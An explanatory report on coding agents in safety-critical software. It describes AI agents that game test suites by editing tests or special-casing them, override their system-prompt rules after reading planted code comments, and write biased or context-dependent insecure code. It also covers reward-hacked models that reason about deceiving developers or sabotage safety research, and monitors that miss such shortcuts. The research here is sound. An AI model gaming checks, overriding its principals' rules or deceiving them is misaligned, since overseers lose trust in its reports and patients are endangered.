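Suppose code has an 80 percent chance of being correct before testing, correct code always passes the test suite, and incorrect code passes 5 percent of the time. A pass then raises confidence that the code is correct to nearly 99 percent. If the agent revises its code until the suite passes, incorrect code might pass 90 percent of the time, and a pass would raise confidence to only about 82 percent. The numbers are invented, but they show why a pass is little evidence of correctness when the agent keeps revising until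 it gets one.

Impossible tasks like these can also arise in everyday work when a test suite is out of date. If the clinical team lowers the limit from 12 units to 10 but one test still requests 12 and expects 12, an agent that follows the specification can't pass that test. It could report the conflict, or it could allow requests for exactly 12 and refuse everything else above 10. With the second option the code passes every test, and nothing in the test report would show that the pump sometimes gives a patient 20 percent too much.

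The more common failure in SpecBench is no less dangerous here. Safety requirements often concern conditions that occur together, such as a stop command that arrives while the battery is low and an alarm is sounding. If the test suite checks each condition separately, the pump can pass and still fail when they coincide. The danger to the patient is the same whether the agent exploited the suite or just built the parts badly, though the difference matters for how far to trust the agent's other work.

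### Remedies

Held-out tests are the most direct remedy. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, successful cheating on their impossible tasks fell almost to zero, but the models also did worse on the ordinary versions. Giving the models read-only access to the tests restored most of the legitimate performance and stopped them from editing tests, but they could still write special cases.

A manufacturer could let the agent see some tests during development and keep others hidden for acceptance. The hidden tests lose their value if the manufacturer reports every failure to the agent in detail, because after enough rounds the agent has in effect seen them. They also have to cover the combinations and invalid inputs that matter on the ward, or they will miss the same kinds of faults that the supervised compiler's tests missed.

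Showing the agent harder tests is less dependable. When Zhao and colleagues added combined features to the visible tests, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task, but it grew by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks.

Randomised testing uses a program to generate inputs instead of taking them from a fixed list. For the pump, the program would produce thousands of random request sequences and check after each delivery that the last 60 minutes contain no more than 10 units. No one has to work out the expected dose for each sequence, because the test checks the rule directly. A memorised table would fail at once, and so would code that enforces the limit only for a request of exactly 12. But random requests would almost never expose a fault that appears only under one rare condition. If one input in a million triggers the fault, a thousand random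 tests have about a 0.1 percent chance of finding it. The benchmarks here all used fixed tests, so they don't measure how much randomisation reduces cheating in practice.

Instructions are easy to add and have large measured effects. When Ludwig and colleagues added a paragraph that told agents to work out their own solution and listed the sources they must not use, attempts at shortcuts fell to between 0.9 and 14.2 percent. Cutting off the network hardly changed the rate of attempts, but it sharply reduced how many succeeded on the benchmark where shortcuts had worked most often. A manufacturer would therefore want both a clear instruction and an isolated machine.

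Instructions are limited because the most effective ones name the shortcut in advance. The general warning in Roth and colleagues' test roughly halved the rate for four models and failed with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even an exact ban left room for interpretation. In one run, GLM-5.2's reasoning included the rule against reading the forbidden files, followed by the question of whether it could still run them. Someone writing instructions for a pump project can forbid editing the tests, but probably can't list every way the code could pass them without doing its job.

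An agent also needs an acceptable way to stop. Zhong and colleagues let models end a task by flagging it for a human when they found it contradictory. On the tasks built from real projects, this reduced the cheating rate from 54 to 9 percent for GPT-5 and from 49 to 12 percent for o3, another OpenAI model, with only a small loss on ordinary tasks. The effect was much smaller for Claude Opus 4.1. These models date from 2025, and the experiment is worth repeating because current models cheat on 78 percent or more of such tasks. In the example of the outdated test, a flag would take perhaps an hour of an engineer's time, and somebody who understands the pump would decide which number is right. The option helps only if the manufacturer's process treats a flagged task as a useful result instead of restarting the agent until every test passes.

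Model developers can also discourage shortcuts during training. The Qwen Team monitored the steps an agent took to reach each answer and reduced its reward for suspicious ones. According to *The Verification Horizon*, the share of runs that passed with the help of a detected shortcut fell from 28.57 to 0.56 percent, while the share that passed without one rose from 40 to 61 percent.

But the Qwen Team used the same monitor to train the model and to score it, so a good score could mean either that the model had learned to avoid shortcuts or that it had learned to take ones the monitor doesn't detect. The team updated the monitor during training as reviewers found new tricks, which makes undetected shortcuts less likely but doesn't rule them out. METR raises the same concern about future models. It finds some reassurance in how openly GPT-5.6 Sol cheats, because this suggests that OpenAI would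 also detect more worrying tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. Rewarding a model for cheating may also change how it behaves outside coding, which gives developers another reason to prevent it. A pump maker that buys the finished model can't inspect how it was trained or scored, so it has to rely on tests that the agent had no access to.

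## Value judgements built into generated code

Hidden tests can check only the requirements that somebody wrote down. If nobody at a hospital has decided which patients to treat first, no test can cover that decision, but a program that sorts the waiting list still has to put someone at the top. When a request leaves such a question open, the model's code still implements a choice, such as whether to keep patients' names in the logs or whether to stop when a sensor fails.

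### Choices that a request leaves open

Suppose a hospital asks a coding agent for a function that ranks waiting patients by priority, and supplies the format of its patient records. The request doesn't specify how to weigh severity against waiting time, how to break ties, or where to put a patient with no recorded severity. Any program that runs will handle each of these in some particular way.

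*Bias in Computer Systems* (Friedman and Nissenbaum, 1996) distinguishes three origins of unfairness in software. Preexisting bias comes from society or from the people who commission and design a system. If many programs in a model's training data rank insured patients higher, the code it generates may do the same. Technical bias comes from the limits and conveniences of the technology. A function that breaks ties alphabetically by surname always puts Adams ahead of Zhou, without anyone intending to favour Adams. Emergent bias appears only in use, when circumstances change. A score that was fair while nurses entered the severity becomes unfair if the hospital later has patients describe their own symptoms on an English-only form.

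An underspecified request leaves the first two kinds of bias to the model. It also makes the third, emergent bias, more likely, because the model has no information about where the hospital will use the function next year. A reviewer will probably notice that the code awards points for insurance. The tie-break is easier to miss because sorting by name looks like a routine detail. Emergent bias is not present in the code at the time of review.

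### A test for biased code

Researchers have mostly measured bias that shows up when one fact about a person changes. Let p be a protected attribute, such as race or insurance status, and n everything else in the record. A program f is biased with respect to p if, for some person,

f(n, p) ≠ f(n, p′)

where p′ is a different value of the same attribute.

Suppose the agent's ranking function computes

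score = 10 × severity + 2 × hours waited + 5 × insured

where severity runs from 0 to 10 and "insured" is 1 or 0. An uninsured patient with a severity of 6 who has waited two hours scores 64. An insured patient with the same severity who has just arrived scores 65 and goes first. Changing only the first patient's insurance would raise the score from 64 to 69, so the program is biased. The formula makes insurance worth two and a half hours of waiting, an exchange rate that nobody at the hospital chose.

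In *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code*, Rabbi, Ling and colleagues (2026) test a program by creating several versions of a person that differ in one attribute, running the program on each and comparing the answers. This test is easy to automate. It also doesn't require knowing the right answer, which helps in tasks where people disagree about what it is.

But the test misses proxies. A function that ignores insurance but gives the 5 points to patients with a family doctor on record would pass. If 90 percent of insured patients and 40 percent of uninsured ones have a family doctor, the insured still get 2.5 more points on average than the uninsured.

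The test can also flag a correct program as biased. The kidney formula described earlier needs its factor for women, but that factor makes it fail the test for sex. For this reason, Rabbi and colleagues call an attribute protected only if it should not affect the outcome of the task. Someone therefore has to make a value judgement about the task before measuring bias. Their benchmark treats education and employment status as sensitive wherever a task doesn't call for them, and GPT-3.5 wrote more programs biased on these two attributes than on race or gender.

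### How often models write biased rules

The benchmark has 343 tasks, such as deciding who qualifies for a benefit or suits an occupation. Depending on the model, between 28.3 and 60.6 percent of the programs that ran were biased on at least one of seven attributes. One function for choosing journalists rejected every transgender candidate, regardless of their degree. The models' biases also differed. For example, GPT-3.5 tended to favour Black people, while an older Google model tended to favour white people. A hospital that switched models could therefore change which patients are disadvantaged, even if it kept the same request.

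All four models are old (the others were Claude 3 Haiku and a version of CodeLlama), and the prompts listed the sensitive attributes among the data the program could use. These rates therefore can't be applied to current agents or to requests that don't mention race.

Newer models often reason before they answer, which might help them avoid such rules. *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine small models, with at most 32 billion parameters, with and without this step on hiring, college admission and medical treatment tasks. The prompts again supplied the sensitive attributes, including income and insurance status in the medical task, and did not mention fairness. A program counted as biased if it added or subtracted different numbers of points for different groups.

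With reasoning, the average bias rate fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The medical task had the highest bias rate both without reasoning (0.81) and with it (0.54). Code quality also fell, from 0.72 to 0.59. The quality score comes from PyLint, which looks for errors and poor style without running the program. The researchers did not test whether the programs worked.

The two declines are probably connected. The published results for each model show that four of the nine lost between 24 and 70 percent of their quality score, and the same four had the largest drops in bias:

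| Models | Bias rate without reasoning | Bias rate with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Four whose code quality fell most | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| The other five | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| All nine | 0.64 | 0.40 |

The measurement detects scoring rules in the program's text, so a program too incomplete to score anybody would apparently count as unbiased. Some of the improvement may therefore come from programs being less complete. For the five models that kept most of their quality, reasoning made little difference on average.

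Reasoning about fairness also doesn't guarantee fair code. In one case the reasoning included a warning against disadvantaging certain groups, but the code gave an extra point to applicants who were male or whose race was recorded as "minority" or "underrepresented". Rabbi and colleagues found the opposite of the average result. When they told GPT-3.5 to think step by step and ensure fairness, the share of biased programs rose from 60.6 to 72.7 percent. The share also rose for the Google model and hardly changed for the other two. The studies used different models, tasks and prompts, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but a manufacturer can't rely on reasoning to prevent bias.

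### What the request should contain

Small differences in wording had much larger effects. In *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models*, Chen, Tang and Storer (2026) asked GPT-4o for functions that judge a person's credit risk. They generated 100 functions for each wording of the request and ran them on the records of 1,000 borrowers, then on copies with the sex changed. They counted a function as biased if its answer changed for more than about a tenth of the borrowers.

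When the model was told to use every attribute in the record, 62 percent of the functions were biased by sex. When it could choose the attributes it considered essential, the share was 21 percent. Asking the model what a credit decision needs before showing it the list of attributes reduced the share to 1 percent, and telling it that sex was a protected attribute reduced the share to zero. A programmer could easily write "use all the fields" as a seemingly harmless engineering instruction without thinking about sex.

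However, asking first did not reliably reduce bias. Among functions that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, it raised the share biased by race from 7 to 80 percent. Naming the protected attribute was the only approach that worked consistently across all three datasets.

General appeals to fairness worked much less well than stating which facts the program may use. Rabbi and colleagues also had a team of agents write the programs, with separate roles for requirements, design, coding and testing. Adding "consider fairness to avoid social bias" to every role raised the share of biased programs from 24.5 to 31.1 percent. Removing the requirements and testing roles raised it to 37 percent, but removing only the tester lowered it, so the requirements role seems to have mattered most. These were single runs with GPT-3.5, but they fit the credit results.

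The hospital could add the instruction "do not use insurance status" if somebody thought of it. To catch attributes that nobody thinks to exclude, Rabbi and colleagues built a checker that forbids every attribute the task description doesn't require. After three rounds of repair, it had cut the share of biased programs from 48.4 to 16.9 percent. They accept that the rule will sometimes exclude an attribute the program needs, because they expect the resulting error to be detectable. That is optimistic for the kidney calculator, because if the request failed to mention sex, the checker could remove the factor for women and few doctors would notice the error.

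### Security that varies with the customer

The quality of the code a model writes can also depend on who the code is for. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. CrowdStrike's researchers took 50 coding tasks and added irrelevant details about the customer, such as "for a financial institution based in Taiwan". They used 121 such variations and tried each combination of task and variation five times, sending 30,250 prompts to every model they tested.

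DeepSeek-R1 produced vulnerable code in 19 percent of its answers when the prompt had no added context, and in 27.2 percent when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. Its code was also significantly less secure when the prompt mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. The model refused 45 percent of the Falun Gong requests outright, sometimes after writing a detailed plan for the program in its reasoning.

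Each variation rests on 250 answers. If the baseline does too, and the answers are independent, the 95 percent range for the difference is about

0.272 − 0.19 ± 1.96 × √(0.19 × 0.81 / 250 + 0.272 × 0.728 / 250) ≈ 0.08 ± 0.07

or between 1 and 16 percentage points. With 121 variations, about six would cross that line by chance. Chance is a less convincing explanation for a cluster of effects on subjects that the Chinese government censors, but the size of any one of them is very uncertain.

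Another language model judged whether each answer was vulnerable. A person checked 85 of its verdicts and found that it had identified vulnerable code correctly in 91 percent of them. That is accurate enough to estimate a rough rate, but the model could still have judged code more strictly when the code mentioned Tibet. CrowdStrike does not report hiding such words from the model.

CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It tentatively suggests that training the model to follow the Communist Party's values, as Chinese rules require, also taught it to associate certain names with something bad, and that this association affected its code. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to test this explanation. It also has a commercial interest in the finding, because it sells security products, including some for AI systems, and advertises them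 beneath the study. A smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers often showed even stronger effects, but the same team ran that test and used the same judge. A convincing replication would need an independent team, reviewers who can't see the customer's name, and current models.

Until then, a company that supplies control systems can easily run its own check by sending the same request with and without the plant's name and location and comparing the results. It can instead leave those details out of the prompt.

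### The developer's identity

*When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether generated code also depends on who asks for it. The researchers gave two models 1,055 programming contest problems that had nothing to do with people, and described the developer in 18 ways, combining nationality, gender and experience. They had first tried five ways of presenting the description and kept the one that produced the most references to it, so the effects may be weaker in everyday use.

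Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 67.6 percent of the problems with no description of the developer and 66 percent on average with one. Its score was lower with all 18 descriptions, but only one drop was statistically significant after correction, to 64 percent for a junior non-binary developer from India. GPT-OSS-120B did better with all 18 descriptions, by 4.5 points on average. However, many of its answers broke off before the end, and it lost 275 without a description and about 203 on average with one. If the missing answers counted as failures, this difference could explain most or all of the gain.

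The clearest effect was on how easy Gemini's code was to maintain. The paper's abstract calls this effect negligible, but the detailed results do not support that. Gemini's code averaged 75.6 on a maintainability index when the developer was not described, and 65.8 when the developer was described as a junior woman from Spain. Code for junior developers generally scored lower than code for senior ones. Part of the gap may come from extra comments, some in the developer's own language, because the index depends on the number of lines. GPT-OSS-120B showed no significant difference, and neither model's code was consistently less secure for any group.

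It can be reasonable to explain more to a beginner in a chat, but changes to a pump's stop routine that depend on who typed the request are hard to justify. Coding tools that store facts about their users could add those facts to a request without the developer noticing.

### Preferred suppliers

A program that converts speech to text or sends an alert often relies on another company's service, and the choice of company is rarely in the request. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Hand*, studied seven models from 2023 and 2024 in 30 such situations. They measured concentration with the Gini index. If n suppliers appear in the generated code, and xᵢ is the number of uses of supplier i, counted from the least used to the most used, then

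GI = Σ (2i − n − 1) xᵢ / (n × Σ xᵢ)

The index is 0 when every supplier appears equally often. The median was 0.80, the value when one of five suppliers accounts for all the uses, or when two of ten share them equally. Google and Amazon appeared most often in most situations. In speech recognition, 98.6 percent of DeepSeek-V2.5's programs used Google's service.

DeepSeek has no obvious reason to promote Google, so its models most likely use Google's service because it is common in the public code that models are trained on. Human programmers also have habits, and some of the concentration on particular services may reflect how well those services work.

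Replacing a supplier the user has already chosen is harder to defend. One of the researchers asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to debug a program that used Dragonfly, a free speech-recognition tool. The model rewrote the program to use Google's paid service instead. GPT-3.5, given the same request, fixed the fault and kept Dragonfly. Zhang and colleagues report that instructions reduced such replacements but did not eliminate them.

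In a safety-critical system, dependence on the service is a bigger concern than its cost. A voice alarm that used to run inside the building may now need an internet connection, and its manufacturer may not discover this until the connection fails. If models lead thousands of manufacturers to use the same few suppliers, an outage like Amazon's in October 2025 will also stop more equipment at once.

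### Following the specification or supplying defaults

People disagree about what a model should do when a request leaves questions open. On one view, it should implement the specification and add nothing. The clinical team has the authority to weigh one patient against another, and nobody can fairly hold the team responsible for a rule it never saw. A reviewer can also check such code against the specification line by line. The Dragonfly case supports this view because the developer had made a choice and the model overrode it.

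But this view is impossible to follow literally, because the ranking function must put tied patients in some order, and any order adds to a specification that doesn't give one. Rabbi and colleagues' checker, which seems to follow the task strictly, also applies a default by forbidding whatever the task doesn't require, and that default is a bad one for the kidney calculator. Literal obedience can also do harm directly, as when GPT-4o followed an instruction to use every field and wrote its most biased credit functions.

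The alternative view is that a model should choose sound defaults, as a competent engineer would, and declare them. It might break ties by arrival time, keep patients' names out of the logs, and list both choices for the hospital. This helps most when nobody on the team has the expertise to ask about such choices. But it isn't obvious whose idea of "sound" the model should apply, and a wrong default will be repeated in every hospital that uses the same model. The declarations can also be inaccurate, like the reasoning in which a model warned against unfairness before writing unfair code. People may not read a long list of them, and the model may not keep to its defaults over hours of work under conflicting instructions.

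The second position is still better, because the code will fill a gap in the specification either way, and somebody can correct a declared choice. The declaration should be in the program rather than in a message at the end of the session. In the ranking function, the weight for insurance could be a named setting with the value zero, with a test that changes a patient's insurance and checks that the score stays the same. A clinician can approve that setting without reading the rest of the code, and the test will fail if a later edit restores the points for insurance.

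Some questions shouldn't have a default answer. When either answer could injure someone, as with the failed flow sensor, the agent can leave the setting empty and prevent the program from starting until a named person fills it in. This delays the work, and a team that had to answer fifty such questions would soon answer them carelessly, so the agent should leave settings empty only for choices that could create a hazard. Identifying those choices requires someone who knows the ward.

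## How a coding model's priorities shift during work and during training

Suppose the clinical team has decided that the infusion pump must stop and sound an alarm when its flow sensor fails. The agent writes that rule into the first file it edits, but the rule still holds forty files later only if the agent has applied it every time. An agent can follow an instruction at the start of a job and no longer follow it by the end. This gradual move away from a given objective or constraint is called goal drift.

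### What counts as goal drift

An agent that departs from its instructions may be refining the task. Siu and colleagues describe a support agent asked to find out why one user cannot log in. Looking up that user's account settings is part of the job even if nobody mentioned it, but changing the password rules for the whole organisation is a new objective that nobody authorised. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build browser games over about a thousand model calls, measures this difference. On large tasks, the share of GPT-6.1 Sol's work that followed its own initial plan fell from 100 to 91.4 percent in the last quarter of a run, but all of the work served the goal. In most such cases across the benchmark, someone had approved a wider scope after the agent wrote the plan. Over full runs, every agent tested devoted at least 96 percent of its work to what the user had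 asked for.

A supplier can also replace the model behind a product name. If the pump team's agent behaves differently on Monday than it did on Friday, the team may be using a different model, which it could confirm from a record of the version number. Training, by contrast, changes the model itself, so the new behaviour appears from the first request of every session.

To help tell whether a shift arose during work or during training, the team can open a new session with the same model version and repeat the request. If the agent now follows the constraint, something in the old session probably caused the change. If it doesn't, the team should look at the version and how it was trained.

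Lost information can also look like drift. When a session outgrows the amount of text a model can process, the software around it replaces the older parts with a summary, a step called compaction. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, warns that compaction can silently erase parts of the record. If the summary omits the sensor rule, the agent can break the rule without having weighed it against anything, because the rule is no longer in its input. Repeating the rule in every prompt would fix this. Memory limits don't explain every failure, though. The survey describes a test in which agents ran a simulated vending-machine business, and every model had some runs that collapsed into loops from which it rarely recovered. The collapses showed no clear connection with how full the model's memory was.

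*ContextEcho* (2026) collected 57 real, long coding sessions and found that even frontier models can depart from their usual manner as assistants after such sessions. A change of manner is different from a dropped constraint, because an agent could change its tone and still apply the sensor rule in every file.

### Drift in a trading simulation

The method that later studies adapted to code comes from Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*. They gave agents the role of a portfolio manager with one goal, such as maximising profit or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Simulated news and emails then argued for the opposite goal without ever ordering a change. If φ_b is the share of the budget that the agent invests in line with its goal when nobody pushes, and φ_e the share under pressure, the score is

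drift = φ_b − φ_e

or zero if the agent does better under pressure. An agent whose share falls from 80 to 60 percent scores 0.2. All four models, which date from 2024, drifted to some degree, though the best kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens. Arike and colleagues also found that a more emphatic statement of the goal significantly reduced drift in every model.

Newer models do much better in this simulation, but they can still go wrong when they take over another model's work. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) saw practically no drift over 30 steps in any of the newer models they tested. They then had these models take over from GPT-4o mini, an older model, after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across the trading experiments.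 An agent that takes over a half-finished pump project is in a similar position.

The same study gives a reason to distrust a quick compliance test before a project starts. Qwen3-235B was among the better models at following its original goal when a user bluntly contradicted it, but it was also one of the models that inherited the drift.

### Twelve coding tasks with arguments in the comments

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) moved the experiment from stock trading to software. Its agents worked on small but realistic projects under a rule that favoured one value over another. The rule was in the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions a model receives before any request. In an analytics platform, the agent had to send user records onward either with names and contact details, to keep the data useful, or without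 them, to protect privacy. In a login system, it had to either write test passwords into the source code for convenience or keep them out. In a payment service, it had to either skip a repeated check of the user's authorisation to save time or perform the check before every sensitive operation.

Each run consisted of 12 tasks in random order. In half the conditions, comments in the code argued against the rule. Some were friendly tips from a supposed colleague, while others posed as notices from a security review or the legal department. Saebo and colleagues tested both versions of each rule, with and without such comments, ten times per condition. With three projects and three models, that makes

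3 × 4 × 10 × 3 = 360 runs, or 4,320 tasks.

The comments had their strongest effects in these conditions:

| Rule in the system prompt | Comments argue for | GPT-5 mini | Haiku 4.5 | Grok Code Fast 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send full user records | Privacy | Almost always broke the rule | Drifted markedly | No deliberate violations |
| Remove personal details | Useful data | Almost no violations | Almost no violations | Deliberate violations |
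| Write test passwords into the code | Security | Violations rose over time | Violations rose over time | Violations rose even without comments |
| Skip the repeated authorisation check | Security | From 0 to 100% by task 9 | Few violations | Few violations |

Two of the models drifted mostly towards security and privacy, against their instructions, and resisted comments that pushed the other way. Grok Code Fast 1 instead dropped the privacy rule and stated in its messages that it was exporting records without anonymisation to preserve data for machine learning.

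The main measure was a search for telltale text in the code, such as the call that performs the authorisation check. This search can't distinguish a decision from an oversight, so a second model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged whether each violation was clearly intended. In the payment service, its judgements showed the same rise for GPT-5 mini, from no deliberate violations to 100 percent by the ninth task. In the login system, it did not confirm that the violations that occurred without any comments were intended, so the agents may have left out the passwords by mistake.

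Ten runs per condition is a small number. If all ten agents break the rule at some task, the true rate could still be as low as

0.05^(1/10) ≈ 74 percent

at the usual 95 percent confidence. That is more than enough to establish the effect for GPT-5 mini, though not its exact size. The explanation is less secure. An agent at its ninth task has done more work than at its first, but it has also read more arguments against the rule, and the design cannot fully separate the two. All three are small models from 2025, and the rules were somewhat contrived so that software could score each choice as one thing or the other. How current flagship agents would behave on a large project is an open question.

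A reviewer who checked only the first few files of the payment service would have found an agent that followed its instructions.

### Is it a fault to override an unsafe instruction?

Most engineers would prefer the code GPT-5 mini wrote for the payment service to the code it was told to write. They would also want passwords kept out of source code, as any careful programmer would. Human professionals are not supposed to follow a dangerous instruction just because a client gave it, and developers deliberately train models to protect security and privacy. On this view, the agents behaved well, and it is unfair to call their behavior "drift".

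An instruction that looks unsafe can be right. Suppose the pump's specification requires the stop button to work without a login check, but an agent that favours security adds one. If the hospital's login server is down when a nurse presses stop, the drug keeps flowing. Even a working check takes time, about 150 milliseconds according to one comment in the experiment. Nobody would notice that delay in a payment, but a protective relay on a power line may have only about 100 milliseconds to detect a fault and cut the current.

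The agent also had no good reason to accept the comments as instructions. Siu and colleagues argue that text an agent finds in a document carries no authority of its own, no matter who is said to have written it. Saebo and colleagues conclude that anyone who can add comments to a codebase could steer an agent by inventing a security concern. Yet a genuine notice from the legal department might also appear as a comment, and a human programmer would be wrong to ignore it. The sensible response is to stop and ask which instruction stands.

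Refusing openly is therefore not a fault, and the experiment didn't count refusals as violations. The agent was at fault because it replaced someone else's decision with its own partway through the work. The payment service could end up with eight modules that trust an earlier check and four that repeat it, which neither the performance team nor the security team had asked for. Developers also can't rely on agents to drift towards safety, since similar comments led Grok Code Fast 1 to expose personal data.

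### How small risks accumulate

A constraint can fail over a long project even if the agent's priorities never move. If each change has a probability p of breaking the constraint, and the changes are independent, the chance of at least one break in n changes is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With a 1 percent chance per change and 200 changes, that is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87 percent.

A reviewer who checked one change at random would find nothing wrong 99 times out of 100. To keep the chance of any break below 5 percent over the whole project, the chance of a break in each change would have to be below about 1 in 3,900.

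Independence matters a lot. Suppose instead that the constraint is awkward to follow in one project out of ten, where the agent breaks it in 10 percent of changes, and that the agent never breaks it in the other nine. The average is still 1 percent per change, but only about 10 percent of projects now have any violations, and each of those has around twenty. A manufacturer that knows only the average can't tell these situations apart.

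In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) studied ordinary mistakes by giving ten current agents 280 chains of 20 requests. Each request opened a new conversation, and the agent worked on whatever code the previous request had left behind, without learning whether it was correct. The agents completed 95 percent of individual requests. If failures were independent, about 36 percent of chains (0.95²⁰) would have no failures, and the measured figure was 39 percent. About another 12 percent failed at some point but worked by the end.

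The compounding formula predicts the clean runs well, although the failures were far from independent. On the first attempt, all ten agents failed on the same 16 percent of the chains and all ten succeeded on another 16 percent. Agents failed about twice as often on requests that started from broken code as on those that started from working code. Telling the agents once that verification had failed, and giving them one chance to repair the code, raised the share of completed chains from 51 to 59 percent.

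Since every request began in a fresh conversation, this decline came from mistakes left in the code and cannot have been drift within a session. Continuous sessions show much the same pattern. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had agents extend one feature through several stages in a single session. The agents passed the first stage in 62.7 percent of cases, but the whole feature worked at the end in only 28.5 percent. They met a stage's new requirements 70.2 percent of the time when the previous stage had passed, but only 22.6 percent when it had failed. In about 95 percent of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error.

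When a long coding job ends badly, the cause may be an early mistake in the code rather than a change in the model's priorities. Starting a new session removes drift in those priorities, but if the first version of a pump's software counted doses by the clock hour, the software will still count them that way.

### Security after repeated revisions

People often leave security requirements unstated, so security is a natural place to look for erosion. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) started with ten secure samples of C and Java code and asked GPT-4o to improve each one ten times in a row, with no human intervention between rounds. After five rounds, the number of critical vulnerabilities had risen by 37.6 percent. Requests for new features led to 158 vulnerabilities over the experiment, compared with 38 for requests for better security.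 When GPT-4o was first asked to make one memory-management function faster, it removed the bounds checks, which stop a program from writing outside its own memory.

Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with ten rounds of revision in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*. With GPT-4o, 43.7 percent of the programs ended with more vulnerabilities than they started with. For three other models the share was between 4.2 and 10.5 percent, but that count includes only serious vulnerabilities, so the two results can't be compared directly. In one case a user asked for simpler code, and the model deleted a function that validated user input. The database queries were still written in a safe form, so the scanning tools reported nothing new, but the program had lost a layer of protection. A pump could lose a redundant dose check in the same way, and every test would still pass as long as the other check worked.

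Security can improve when the repair loop itself measures it. Agyekum and Santos (2026), in *Does Fixing Break Security?*, studied code that sets up cloud servers and storage. A checking tool reported security failures to the model after each of up to five repairs, and the average pass rate rose from 73 to about 83 percent. Still, 13.8 percent of the 5,968 repair histories contained at least one security check that had passed and then failed. Agyekum and Santos regard most of these as artefacts, because one check can apply to several resources at once, and put the defensible rate at 3.3 percent. That rate may be too low, because their stricter count ignores a case where one of two storage areas loses its encryption, which is a real defect for anyone whose data it holds.

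None of these experiments involved today's leading models. They suggest that repeated revision makes code less secure mainly when the requests concern something other than security and no step in the process checks for it. The code becomes less secure in this case, but the model's priorities may not have changed between the first round and the tenth, and security may never have ranked very high among them.

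### Narrow training with broad effects

Training changes a model's numerical weights, and every customer then receives the changed model. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that narrow training can have surprisingly broad effects. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a small set of 6,000 examples. Each paired a request for code with an answer that contained an undisclosed vulnerability. None of the examples concerned ethics or AI.

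The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, such as saying that AI should rule over humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. This spread from a narrow bad habit to general misconduct is called emergent misalignment.

Two controls help to locate the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the request explained that it was for a computer security class. The effect therefore seems to have depended on giving vulnerable code to someone who hadn't asked for it. A plausible explanation is that the model became more likely to continue text as a character who would do this, and that such a character also has views on other subjects. The effect was less frequent on questions that the researchers had not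 selected, and it was weaker and less consistent in other models.

A company is much more likely to reward a model by accident for cheating on tests than to train it on deliberately written sabotage of its users. Anthropic published a study of the accidental case in November 2025, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. The researchers told a model about ways to cheat on coding tests, either in extra training documents or in its instructions. They then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's real production training that they knew to be exploitable. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point its scores worsened on tests of misalignment unrelated to those tasks. It reasoned about deceiving its developers, cooperated with fictional criminals and, in some runs, undermined safety research it had been asked to help with.

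Ordinary safety training only partly corrected the misalignment. Because that training consisted of chat conversations, the model behaved well in chats but remained misaligned in some agentic tasks. Three measures worked better: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable in this setting. With the last measure, the model still cheated almost all the time, but the wider misalignment fell by 75 to 90 percent. This matches the security-class control, where training on the same code did not cause wider misalignment when the request made the code legitimate.

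The study is closer to real development than Betley and colleagues' experiment because its tasks came from actual training. It is still a laboratory result, because the researchers gave the model knowledge of how to cheat and chose tasks they knew to be vulnerable, and the model was never a product.

### What the 2026 follow-ups add

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested whether rewards for cheating do less harm to a model that has thoroughly absorbed a rule against it. They trained versions of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, to follow a written constitution, one of whose five rules was never to game an evaluation. They then trained these versions and the original model on coding tasks where cheating could earn reward. The original model's rate of cheating on one set of impossible tasks rose from 3 to 38 percent. The versions trained on the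 constitution also learned to cheat, and adding rewards for following the constitution did not reduce the cheating.

The constitution still reduced these versions' cheating on simple writing tasks unlike the ones they had trained on. But it also led the models assigned to monitor the agents to catch fewer of their cheats. In a separate experiment, misconduct that training had tied to particular conditions appeared mostly under those conditions, so a test that never creates those conditions would miss it.

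The follow-up work also suggests that telling a model cheating is acceptable has limited effect. Khursheed and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Jose and Stastny, who tried to convey this message through training documents. The documents did not prevent wider misalignment once the model had learned to cheat. Anthropic's researchers had put the message in the task instructions, which may explain why their results differed.

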